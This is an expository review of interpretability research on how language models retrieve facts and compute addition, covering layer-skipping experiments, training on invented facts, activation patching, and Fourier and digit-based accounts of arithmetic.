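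The two accounts may partly describe the same components. With *b* = 3 and γ = −3, a component contributes 0 in a normal run and 3 once the signal is gone, so it would look like a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components or for recalling capitals. Under either account, a small drop after removing a component is weak evidence that it does little in the intact model.

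### Locking and isolating the subject's state

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg studied how much processing a prompt's subject needs before the model can answer. They ran 2,000 CounterFact prompts on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly with a single-token answer. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

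The "lock" operation copies the subject's state from one layer into every later layer. Other positions can still attend to that state and are processed as usual, but the subject is not processed further. The completion layer is the earliest layer at which the subject can be locked while the model still outputs "German". It averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

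Even when the completion layer is early, the state may not contain "German". The last position still passes through all the later layers, which could copy Merkel's identity from the locked state and then compute her language, much as Merullo and colleagues saw "Poland" appear before "Warsaw".

The "isolate" operation tests which layers the subject needs on the way. It uses a counterfactual prompt of the same length, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To test layers 4 and 8 on their own, the researchers:

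1. feed Merkel's embedding directly into layer 4;
2. feed the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8;
3. give the skipped layers the states from the prompt about Gates.

If the model still answers "German" rather than "English", it doesn't need the skipped layers for that answer. A model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible subsets of layers, so Hochman and colleagues used a greedy search. Starting from the embedding, the search skips as many layers as it can without losing the answer, then does the same from the layer it reaches. In the Merkel example, the completion layer was 9. Skipping to layer 5 changed the answer to "English", but skipping to layer 4 kept "German", and the next skip went to layer 8.

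When they repeated the search without making it stop at the completion layer, it found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Failures when only the final subject state is injected | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.05% | 76.85% |

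Main paths skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of cases in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. In the other two thirds of Llama cases, the search kept every layer up to the end of the path, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths much better than Llama's.

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether the finished state is enough by itself. Hochman and colleagues put it into all the later layers while the earlier layers held the counterfactual subject. This often failed, partly because earlier layers also send information about the subject directly to later words. At least one layer had to do this in 50.1% of Llama's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. The model still needs the finished state, since overwriting it and everything after it lost the right answer in more than 99% of main paths.

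Conflicting information about Gates could also have caused some failures. Putting Merkel's finished state into every layer removes that conflict, but it still failed in 37% of main paths in Llama and 62.65% in Qwen. The early layers may have failed because they don't normally receive a state from that depth.

The alternative paths are harder to interpret than the main ones. They appear only when researchers feed a layer a state that has skipped much of the usual processing, and Hochman and colleagues say the model may never use them in a normal run. Their depth also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received Merkel's most recent state instead of Gates's, path lengths changed little, but the average alternative path ended at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen.

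The greedy search can also miss paths, including shorter ones, because a long skip early on may require more steps later, so it probably underestimates how many paths would work. The test checks only whether the top answer stays the same, so a path can pass even if it makes the model much less confident. Some correct answers may not involve recall, since a model could guess "German" from the name "Angela Merkel".

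The main paths are still good evidence that one layer seldom recalls a fact alone. They are weaker evidence about where the fact is stored, because a layer on the path might hold part of the fact, or it might only join "Angela" to "Merkel" or put the state into a form that the next layer can use. Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. They also suggest that edits succeed by changing a necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. This would explain the results of Hase and colleagues, but Hochman and colleagues did not test it with edits of their own.

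### How the components change during training

The parts of a model that contribute to an answer can change while it trains. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model, using 160 facts in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each token the model predicted, they traced contributions backwards from the output and kept the components whose contribution was above a threshold. They then sorted these components by whether they contributed throughout the sentences, to subjects and answers, to the answers for one relation, or to the answer for one fact. An attention head counted as general if it contributed to more than a tenth of all tokens on average.

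The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General-purpose heads appeared first and more specialised ones later. The number of heads specific to one answer grew from 11 to 99, but their roles changed most often. From one snapshot to the next, such a head kept its role 48% of the time, compared with 95% for general heads. This turnover continued after the model had learned most of the facts. The model first reached 80% accuracy on facts about places at the fifth snapshot, and on facts about people's names at the fourteenth.

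Hakimi and colleagues also report that only about a fifth of the answer-specific heads were the same in the finished model as in the snapshot before it. But more than two thirds of training took place between the two, since the earlier snapshot had seen 838 billion tokens and the finished model about 2.7 trillion. Some of the smaller changes may also come from heads whose contributions were close to the threshold.

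The MLPs looked much steadier, and most kept a general role. This fits the idea that MLPs hold facts while attention heads change how the model retrieves them, but the method also makes that result more likely. It treats all the neurons in a layer's MLP as one component, which will seem general if different neurons respond to different facts. The researchers also used a much higher threshold for MLPs than for heads, and note that this may have made the MLPs look more general than they are.

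## Training models on invented facts

Researchers who train a model on invented facts control when, how often and in what wording each fact appears in the training data. If the model then answers one prompt about a fact correctly but fails on a reworded one, they can look for the cause in its training. They can't do this for a real fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. Pairing invented countries and capitals at random also prevents the model from guessing the answer.

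### What varied biographies change

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained transformers from scratch on their biographies. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half.

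When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Giving each person five biographies, with different wordings and shuffled sentences, raised this to 96.6%. A model more than five times as large, trained on the single biographies, still failed on the test questions after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

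To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped each biography just before each attribute and trained nearly linear probes to predict all six attributes. With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the position directly before the employer's name, where it reached almost 100%. The model seems to have learned to predict the employer from the preceding facts, such as the birth date and university, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

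Shuffling matters more than rewording, as this explanation predicts. Five shuffled copies of the same six sentences gave 70% accuracy, while five rewordings in a fixed order gave 41%.

Geva and colleagues found that the state at a subject's last token becomes enriched with the subject's attributes, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models did this reliably only when the training text was varied. Text about France is varied enough that the state at "France" could well hold its capital, but the state at the name of a town that appears in one much-copied article might not hold the town's attributes.

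Training on varied biographies of some people also helps a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

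Even if a model stores a fact with a person's name, it may fail to answer questions about that fact. In the single biographies, the birth date came directly after the name, so the model had no earlier attribute to use as a cue. It still answered only 33% of the birth date questions correctly. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from the question itself.

### The same facts, two training histories

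Jang and colleagues designed an experiment that separates learning a fact from learning to retrieve it. They invented 2,000 country-capital pairs, 1,000 for earlier training and 1,000 as targets, and trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the same amount of text. One copy saw the first 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw them in five forms: the same statement, the shorter "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital.

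Both models were then trained identically on the target facts, all written as statements. Each fact appeared about eleven times, scattered through ordinary Wikipedia text. The table shows how often each model then wrote the right capital for 300 of the targets, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
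| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "- Capital of X:" (list form) | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |

The statement-only model had learned the facts, since it gave nearly all of them after "is". It produced none of them through the list form, and its score there was still 0.000 after four times as much training on the targets. The difference between the models must come from their earlier training, before either had seen the target facts.

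Neither model saw the list form in training, but that form differs from one of the five earlier forms only by a hyphen at the start. The last two rows are a harder test because their requests share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any earlier form, and the five-form model improved only a little on them. It therefore seems to have learned something fairly narrow about retrieval, mainly that a colon after a country can be followed by the same answer as "is".

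What the model learns from the earlier training hardly depends on which facts are used. When that training paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on the list form still reached 0.639. When it covered only currencies, accuracy reached 0.900. Jang and colleagues also trained models on five relations together. Earlier training on the five forms raised list-form accuracy from 0.004 to 0.989 for currencies and from 0.344 to 0.982 for birth years. Birth years started higher because the model is more likely to write a year than a currency after a colon.

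*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models with about three to four billion parameters. The researchers invented 10,000 people and compared two ways of teaching models the same material about them. Models that saw biographies and questions mixed together scored over 38 percentage points higher on questions about new people than models that saw all the biographies first. In the mixed models, a biography and a question about the same fact usually produced similar internal states. For one attribute, the states met the researchers' similarity threshold for 76% of people, compared with 20% in the models that saw the biographies first. This comparison alone can't show that the similarity causes recall.

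### Changing the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues did intervene. Two of their prompts, "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", are identical up to and including the country. Because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, the states at X are also identical in every layer. But the statement-only model scored 0.995 on one prompt and 0.024 on the other, so the failure must occur at the final position.

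In the list form, the words before the country differ too, so the errors could come from the model's internal state at the country token. To test this, the researchers copied states from "The capital of X is" into the list prompt. Accuracy stayed at 0.000 when they copied the state at the country token, in each of the seven early layers they tried, but rose to 0.963 when they copied the state at the last position, just before the answer. The reverse swap, from the list form into the statement, lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

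The copied state did not need to contain the answer. At layer 4, a state from a prompt about a different country gave 0.951, and one from a prompt about a currency gave 0.946. The model still named the right capital of the country in the prompt, so information about that country must have reached the last position later. This fits the order that Geva and colleagues and Agarwal reported for real facts, in which the request takes effect before the subject does.

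The word "is" explains some of this result. At the start of the network, copying the last state is the same as replacing the colon with "is", which gives 0.948. At layer 4, copying a state from "The weather today is" still gave 0.734, so much of the benefit there came from the word "is". By layer 6, that state had almost no effect (0.018), while states from prompts that named a country still gave at least 0.70, so the useful part of the state now depended on the model having processed a request about some subject.

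Much of the effect lies along a single direction. Jang and colleagues subtracted the model's average state after "The value of X:" from its average state after "The value of X is". Adding the difference to the state on the list prompt raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921. A direction built from birth-year prompts worked almost as well on capitals (0.910), and one built from capitals worked on birth years (0.969, compared with 0.971 for the birth-year direction). This transfer is unsurprising, since both directions mostly reflect the difference between "is" and a colon.

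The researchers then trained the statement-only model on the usual statements about the target facts while changing its state at layer 4. Before each answer, they shifted the state towards the average state for a list, key-value or question prompt, or left it unchanged, choosing at random each time. They calculated these shifts from the earlier facts, so no target country had appeared with its capital in those forms. After training, they removed the shift and tested the model on "The capital of X:".

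| Shift during training | Capitals, Pythia-410M | Capitals, Pythia-1.4B | Capitals, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Birth years, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.266 | 0.482 | 0.246 |
| In a random direction | 0.100 | 0.332 | 0.722 | 0.445 |
| Towards another request form | 0.943 | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.983 |

Every model trained on the same sentences, whichever shift it received. The likely explanation is that training links the answer to whatever state comes just before it. If that state resembles the one after a colon, a colon can later trigger the answer. The test prompt differed from the three forms used for the shifts, but like them it had a colon directly before the answer.

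Swapping states in a finished model shows only that the last state matters for retrieval. The training experiment shows that the same state also matters while the model learns a fact, because it affects which requests will later retrieve that fact. The experiment also makes it harder to say where a fact is stored, since two models can do equally well on one test of the fact and completely differently on another.

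### Several attributes in one vector

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes could read six attributes from one state. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) worked out how a very small model could store several facts in one vector and pick out the right one.

Earlier theory treated facts as stored in the model's weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) showed that a shallow transformer can store facts efficiently as learned links between input and output vectors. If each subject has a fixed random vector, that vector contains no information about the subject's attributes, so the number of attention or MLP weights has to grow with the number of facts.

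Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn the subject vectors too. In their construction, France's vector has one block for each relation: a code for "Paris", a code for "euro" and a code for "French". The prompt's relation tells the MLP which block to let through. One simple gate of this kind is

$$\text{output}_r = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_r + c\,g_r - c)$$

Here *v* is a number between 0 and 1 from the block for relation *r*, *g* is 1 if *r* is the requested relation and 0 otherwise, and *c* is a constant of at least 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. With *v* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, the gate gives 0.8 when *r* is the requested relation and 0 when it isn't. The gate works for any country, so the MLP doesn't need to store any facts about France.

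For *N* subjects and *R* relations, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that vectors of length

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

are enough, with an MLP whose width also grows only with *R* log *N*. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed amount to the length of each vector. The facts still take up space, because every subject needs its own vector, and the total number of parameters is about the same as in the older account. They have moved from the MLP to the table of vectors.

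To see whether ordinary training finds this solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Linear readouts could recover every attribute from the subject vectors almost perfectly, provided the vectors were long enough. The best evidence comes from a transfer test, in which the researchers froze a trained model, invented new facts and calculated subject vectors that would encode them in the same format. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions correctly, which it could not have done if it were a lookup table of the old facts.

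The models' mistakes also fit the account. When the vectors were too short for 16 relations, 78% to 84% of errors gave another attribute of the right subject, as if a model asked for France's capital had answered "euro". The rate expected by chance was 0.37%.

In this small model, the MLP selects facts that are stored elsewhere, whereas Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs store the facts. But each invented subject is a single token with its own vector, while early layers of a pretrained model have to build a vector for a multi-token name like "Michael Jordan". Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five pretrained models by training linear probes on the state at the subject's last token. The probes worked best between about 50% and 80% of the way through the network and noticeably less well on the input vectors, so earlier layers probably add much of the information.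 MLPs could add it, as Geva and colleagues found, and a later component could then select the fact. The evidence from pretrained models is correlational, so it doesn't show that they use a gate like the small model's.

### Two answers to one question

Invented facts also let researchers teach a model two incompatible answers to the same question. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They further trained GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B on all the biographies. The models kept both versions. GPT-2 XL, for example, gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41.

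Ordinary patching needs a second prompt that leads to the desired answer, which here would be a prompt about someone else. Pham and colleagues avoided this by training a second, clean copy of each model without the contradictory biographies. They ran the same prompt through both copies and patched attention outputs at the last position from the clean copy into the conflicted one. They used only prompts where the conflicted copy gave the second version, and counted how often its answer switched to the first.

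The single layer that switched the most answers when patched was always near the end of the network. Patching that layer switched the answer in 21% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 59% to 67% in the other three models. Patching 30 attention heads chosen from across the network raised these rates to between 68% and 98%. No small set of heads seemed to determine the answer in every conflict, since patching the heads that mattered for at least half of the people switched at most 52% of answers.

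Pham and colleagues conclude that conflicts arise in the last layers. Logit-lens results suggested the same. In GPT-2 XL, confidence rose together in the conflicted and clean copies until layer 40 of 48, then kept rising only in the clean copy. But attention heads in the late layers may just pass on an answer retrieved in earlier layers, and the lens can miss a conflict that does not yet affect the words it decodes. The experiments also left out the MLPs.

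The prompts also complicate the interpretation, because they gave the person's birth date and birthplace before asking for the university, and each version of a biography appeared in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a model trained this way may rely on the whole passage as a cue, so the patches may partly reflect how the model recalls a text rather than a fact about a person. The same patches worked less well on conflicts about real people and events.

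### Facts added late and facts met throughout

Pham and colleagues note that the conflicts they added by fine-tuning may differ from those that arise naturally during pretraining. The same concern could apply to any invented fact that a model learns in a short burst at the end of training.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier findings that fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly and that the facts often fail to generalise. For example, a model trained on "A is B" may not learn "B is A", and models often fail to chain two invented facts that they learned separately.

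In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked small models as they trained on facts about invented people. The models first learned which answers were common. Their scores then plateaued before they began to learn about individuals. During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns that recall depends on. The researchers tested this by giving a new model attention patterns from a trained one, and the plateau disappeared. Fine-tuning adds facts to a network that has already developed a way to retrieve them.

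When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small network without attention showed the same collapse, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. But recall can collapse without the facts being lost. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts fell and then returned while training continued on new facts alone, so the training could not have erased the old facts. Fine-tuning there had moved all the old representations together, which hid the facts. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only when the new subjects could not be used to predict their answers.

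In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied how models retrieve facts added by fine-tuning. They taught four models which actors had appeared together in invented films. Then, as the original model read a test sentence, they swapped in the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions. Using the fine-tuned weights at just the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere except those two positions recovered almost none.

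Causal tracing identified the same two positions for facts learned in pretraining, which weakens the objection, at least for token positions. The components may still differ. In Gemma and Llama 3, late MLPs at the last position did much of the retrieval, whereas Geva and colleagues had found that blocking attention did more harm than removing MLPs. Nief and colleagues think their method may explain the difference, since replacing weights leaves earlier computations intact. The timing of the training could also explain it. When they fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, the two positions together again recovered nearly everything, but each recovered less on its own than with the invented films.

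"Brief" training can also mean very different numbers of exposures to each fact. Jang and colleagues trained their models on each target fact about eleven times. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used 100 exposures per fact, and one of the original models was trained for 540 passes over its biographies. Training from scratch on biographies avoids the problem of late learning, but the resulting model is also atypical because it has been trained on almost nothing else.

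The objection applies most strongly to the exact scores. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the statement-only versions of the models scored 0.000 (Pythia-410M), 0.048 (Llama 3.2 1B) and 0.603 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) on the list form. Qwen had presumably learned more about lists and colons in pretraining, so the same training may cause complete failure in one model and only partial failure in another. A more direct test would spread one set of invented facts throughout a model's pretraining, add a matching set by fine-tuning, and run the same patches on both.

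## How a model adds two numbers

When a pretrained model recalls a fact, MLPs at the subject's position do much of the early processing, whereas the MLPs that matter most for adding two numbers are at the last token. Researchers largely agree on how information about the numbers reaches that token, but disagree about what the MLPs then do with it.

### From the two numbers to the last token

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) gave the first causal account of this route. The study mainly used GPT-J, with questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" after two solved examples. The researchers patched one MLP or attention layer at a time, at a single token position, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The largest effects came from the first MLP at each number, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last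 token, and MLPs around layer 20 at the last token.

This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the last token and that late MLPs there produce the sum. But a late MLP could also have a large effect because it holds the two numbers. To check, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions with different numbers but the same sum, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Copying a component between these questions should still have an effect if it holds the numbers, but not if it holds only the sum.

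In GPT-J, the late MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs when the sums differed, but 4.4% when the sums were the same. Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B showed similar drops. The attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same, as expected if they carry the numbers being added rather than the result. The measure divides by probabilities that can be very small, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate peaks. However, Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions using log probabilities.

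The late MLPs mattered much less when the model only had to copy a number from the prompt (their share was 8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%). At layer 19, half of the 400 most influential neurons were the same for sums written in digits and in words, but the overlap between sums and facts was no greater than chance.

### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found the same route in Llama 3 8B and then examined individual neurons in its late MLPs. They patched one neuron at a time to find the important ones, then plotted the activation of each against the two numbers in the prompt. Many had a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226−68, and its output raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to even results, to a particular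 remainder, or to an input number within some range.

An invented example for 6+8 shows how such neurons could produce an answer together:

| The neuron is active when the result | Numbers whose logits it raises |
|---|---|
| is between 10 and 19 | 10, 11, 12, … 19 |
| is even | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, … |

If each neuron adds 1 to the logits it raises, the logit for 14 rises by 3 and no other number's logit rises by more than 2. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that models recall facts in a similar way, by adding partial answers.

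Nikankin and colleagues measured faithfulness by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit, then rescaling so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced by its average scores 0. Their circuit of attention heads and whole MLPs scored 0.96. A circuit can score this high even on sums it gets wrong, because a wrong answer's logit can be only slightly higher than the right one's. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness.

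An automated test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% to an average of 66% on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. No single type was essential, because several types contribute to each answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising answers and following a general algorithm. They expected the model to fail on prompts that matched too few neurons, but the prompts it got wrong matched more neurons on average than those it got right. However, the neurons' combined effect on the right answer's logit was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

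### Numbers as angles

Other studies describe the same calculation using Fourier features, which represent a number as the sine and cosine of an angle, like a position on a clock face. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 are all at the same point.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They used the logit lens on each component as the model answered prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93". Some components raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of all even numbers, or of all numbers ending in 8.

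In Fourier terms, waves with long periods give the answer's rough size, while waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 give its remainders. Zhou and colleagues removed each kind from the components' outputs and measured the model's accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

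The model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 when the MLPs lacked long-period components, and missed by less than 6 when attention lacked short-period ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes the remainders. Baeumel and colleagues cite a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found one pathway for the rough size and another for the last digit.

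In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a model's representation of a number as a helix, made up of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. They propose that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. Earlier researchers had proposed this method, known as the "Clock" algorithm, for small networks trained on modular addition.

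On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* is at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*. For 6+8, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of angles | What the position shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | It ends in 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | It is 14 or 114 |

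The model's state contains the sines and cosines of these angles rather than the angles themselves, so it can't simply add the numbers it holds. It could instead use the standard formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For period 10, these give

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = (-0.809)(0.309) - (-0.588)(-0.951) = -0.809$$

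$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = (-0.588)(0.309) + (-0.809)(-0.951) = 0.588$$

This is the point at 144°, where 4, 14 and 24 all lie.

The model could choose an answer by scoring each number on how close it is to the correct point on every circle. One possible score is the cosine of the angle between the number's point and the correct one, summed over the four circles. If the correct answer is 14, then 14 scores 4.00, 24 scores 3.81 and 13 scores 1.12, so a little noise would be much more likely to make the model answer 24 than 13. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The numbers 14 and 114 share a position on all four circles, so the model needs something else, such as the straight line, to tell them apart.

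Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the state at the first number with the state their fitted helix predicted. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 when they patched in the real state. They also tried a fit that used nine quantities, like the helix, but captured as much of the variation between states as possible without assuming circles. It raised the logit by up to 6.13. So the nine quantities in the helix contain most of the information GPT-J needs about the number.

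In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. This agrees well with the route that Stolfo and colleagues found. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find inside the model the multiplications that the trigonometric formulas require. They have good evidence that GPT-J represents both the inputs and the sum on circles, but that it uses trigonometry to get from one to the other is still a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of the other models'.

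### Separate neurons for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each digit in the models' representations of numbers. They trained probes to read the units, tens and hundreds digits, each as one of ten positions on its own circle. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, these probes recovered every digit of about nine in ten unseen numbers. A probe trained to read the whole number from one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

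They also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. When the model is answering "375+0=", moving the tens digit halfway round its circle should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer about 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too.

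Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that add the digits. They scored each MLP neuron by how well its activation distinguished the digit pairs in one column, such as 7+1 from 7+2 in the units, and grouped the high-scoring neurons by column. For 347+231, the units, tens and hundreds groups would produce 8, 7 and 5. They then replaced one group's activations with those from another sum. The table shows how often this changed only the intended digit of the answer.

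| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

The separation is only partial. When the researchers replaced the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points, but the probability of an answer in which the tens digit also changed rose by 11. The rates may also be somewhat high because the researchers used the cutoff for group membership that worked best.

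To study carries, the researchers took the activations of the units neurons from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, and put them into the model's run on 347+231. The answer should become 582 if these neurons also pass on the carry, and 572 if they don't. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The same happened with a carry from the tens to the hundreds.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. The tens neurons might instead compute the carry from the units digits of the two input numbers. In the patched run those digits are still 7 and 1, so the tens neurons would not add a carry.

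### Whether these accounts are rivals

The three accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds to even results can be described as following a simple pattern, as following a wave with period 2, or as part of the units group. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each of ten layers. They found a neuron in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that many of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics are pieces of digit-by-digit addition, though they examined the patterns only by eye.

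Kantamneni and Tegmark found stronger evidence connecting simple patterns with Fourier features. They took the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons and described each one's input with a formula built from waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with the values from these formulas, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Each formula has only 27 adjustable numbers, too few to fit an arbitrary pattern across 10,000 sums. So a few waves explain most, but not all, of what these neurons do.

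The accounts also count neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer are enough to produce the answer. The digit groups in Llama 3 8B contain about 60%, but these are neurons whose activity varies with the digits, whether or not they affect the answer.

A third apparent conflict is about what attention does. Zhou and colleagues found that attention works out the remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the calculation. They studied different models, and Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs, but their methods may also explain the difference. In GPT-J, five late attention heads pass the sum from earlier MLPs to the output. Zhou and colleagues analysed what each component adds to the logits, so heads like these would look as if they had calculated the remainders themselves.

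The three accounts would still differ in some ways even if they all describe the same neurons. In the digit-wise account, the numbers 30 to 39 share one position on the circle for tens. On a circle with period 100, they spread over an arc of about 32°. High probe accuracy can't show which of these two layouts is right, because a probe that rounds to the nearest of ten positions allows an error of 18°, and even on the period-100 circle each of these numbers is within 16.2° of the middle of its group.

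Patching could show whether the model represents the sum's tens digit or its rough size. Suppose researchers find the feature that carries this information and copy only that feature from 47+35=82 into 47+31=78, leaving the ones digit at 8. If the feature represents a tens digit of 8, the answer should become 88. If it represents a position near 82 on a continuous circle, the answer should stay at 78, the closest number to 82 that ends in 8.

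Evidence that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm rather than another method would have to come from the step that turns the two input helices into the helix for the sum. Researchers would need to find neurons that compute products such as cos α cos β and show that changing those products changes the sum as the formulas predict. Until then, a large set of pattern-matching neurons could also explain this step.

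### What linear probes show about the order of steps

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes and the logit lens to find where each kind of information appears in the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. By about layer 14, probes could distinguish sums of the form a+b, b+a and a+a. They could decode carries and the result almost perfectly by layer 19, and the result's individual digits after about layer 28. The right answer first became the logit lens's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

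The tests may explain why the model seemed to work out the result long before its digits, which would be a strange order. The probes for the result distinguished sums within narrow ranges, such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit varies. The digit probes had to work across a much wider range of sums, which is probably harder.

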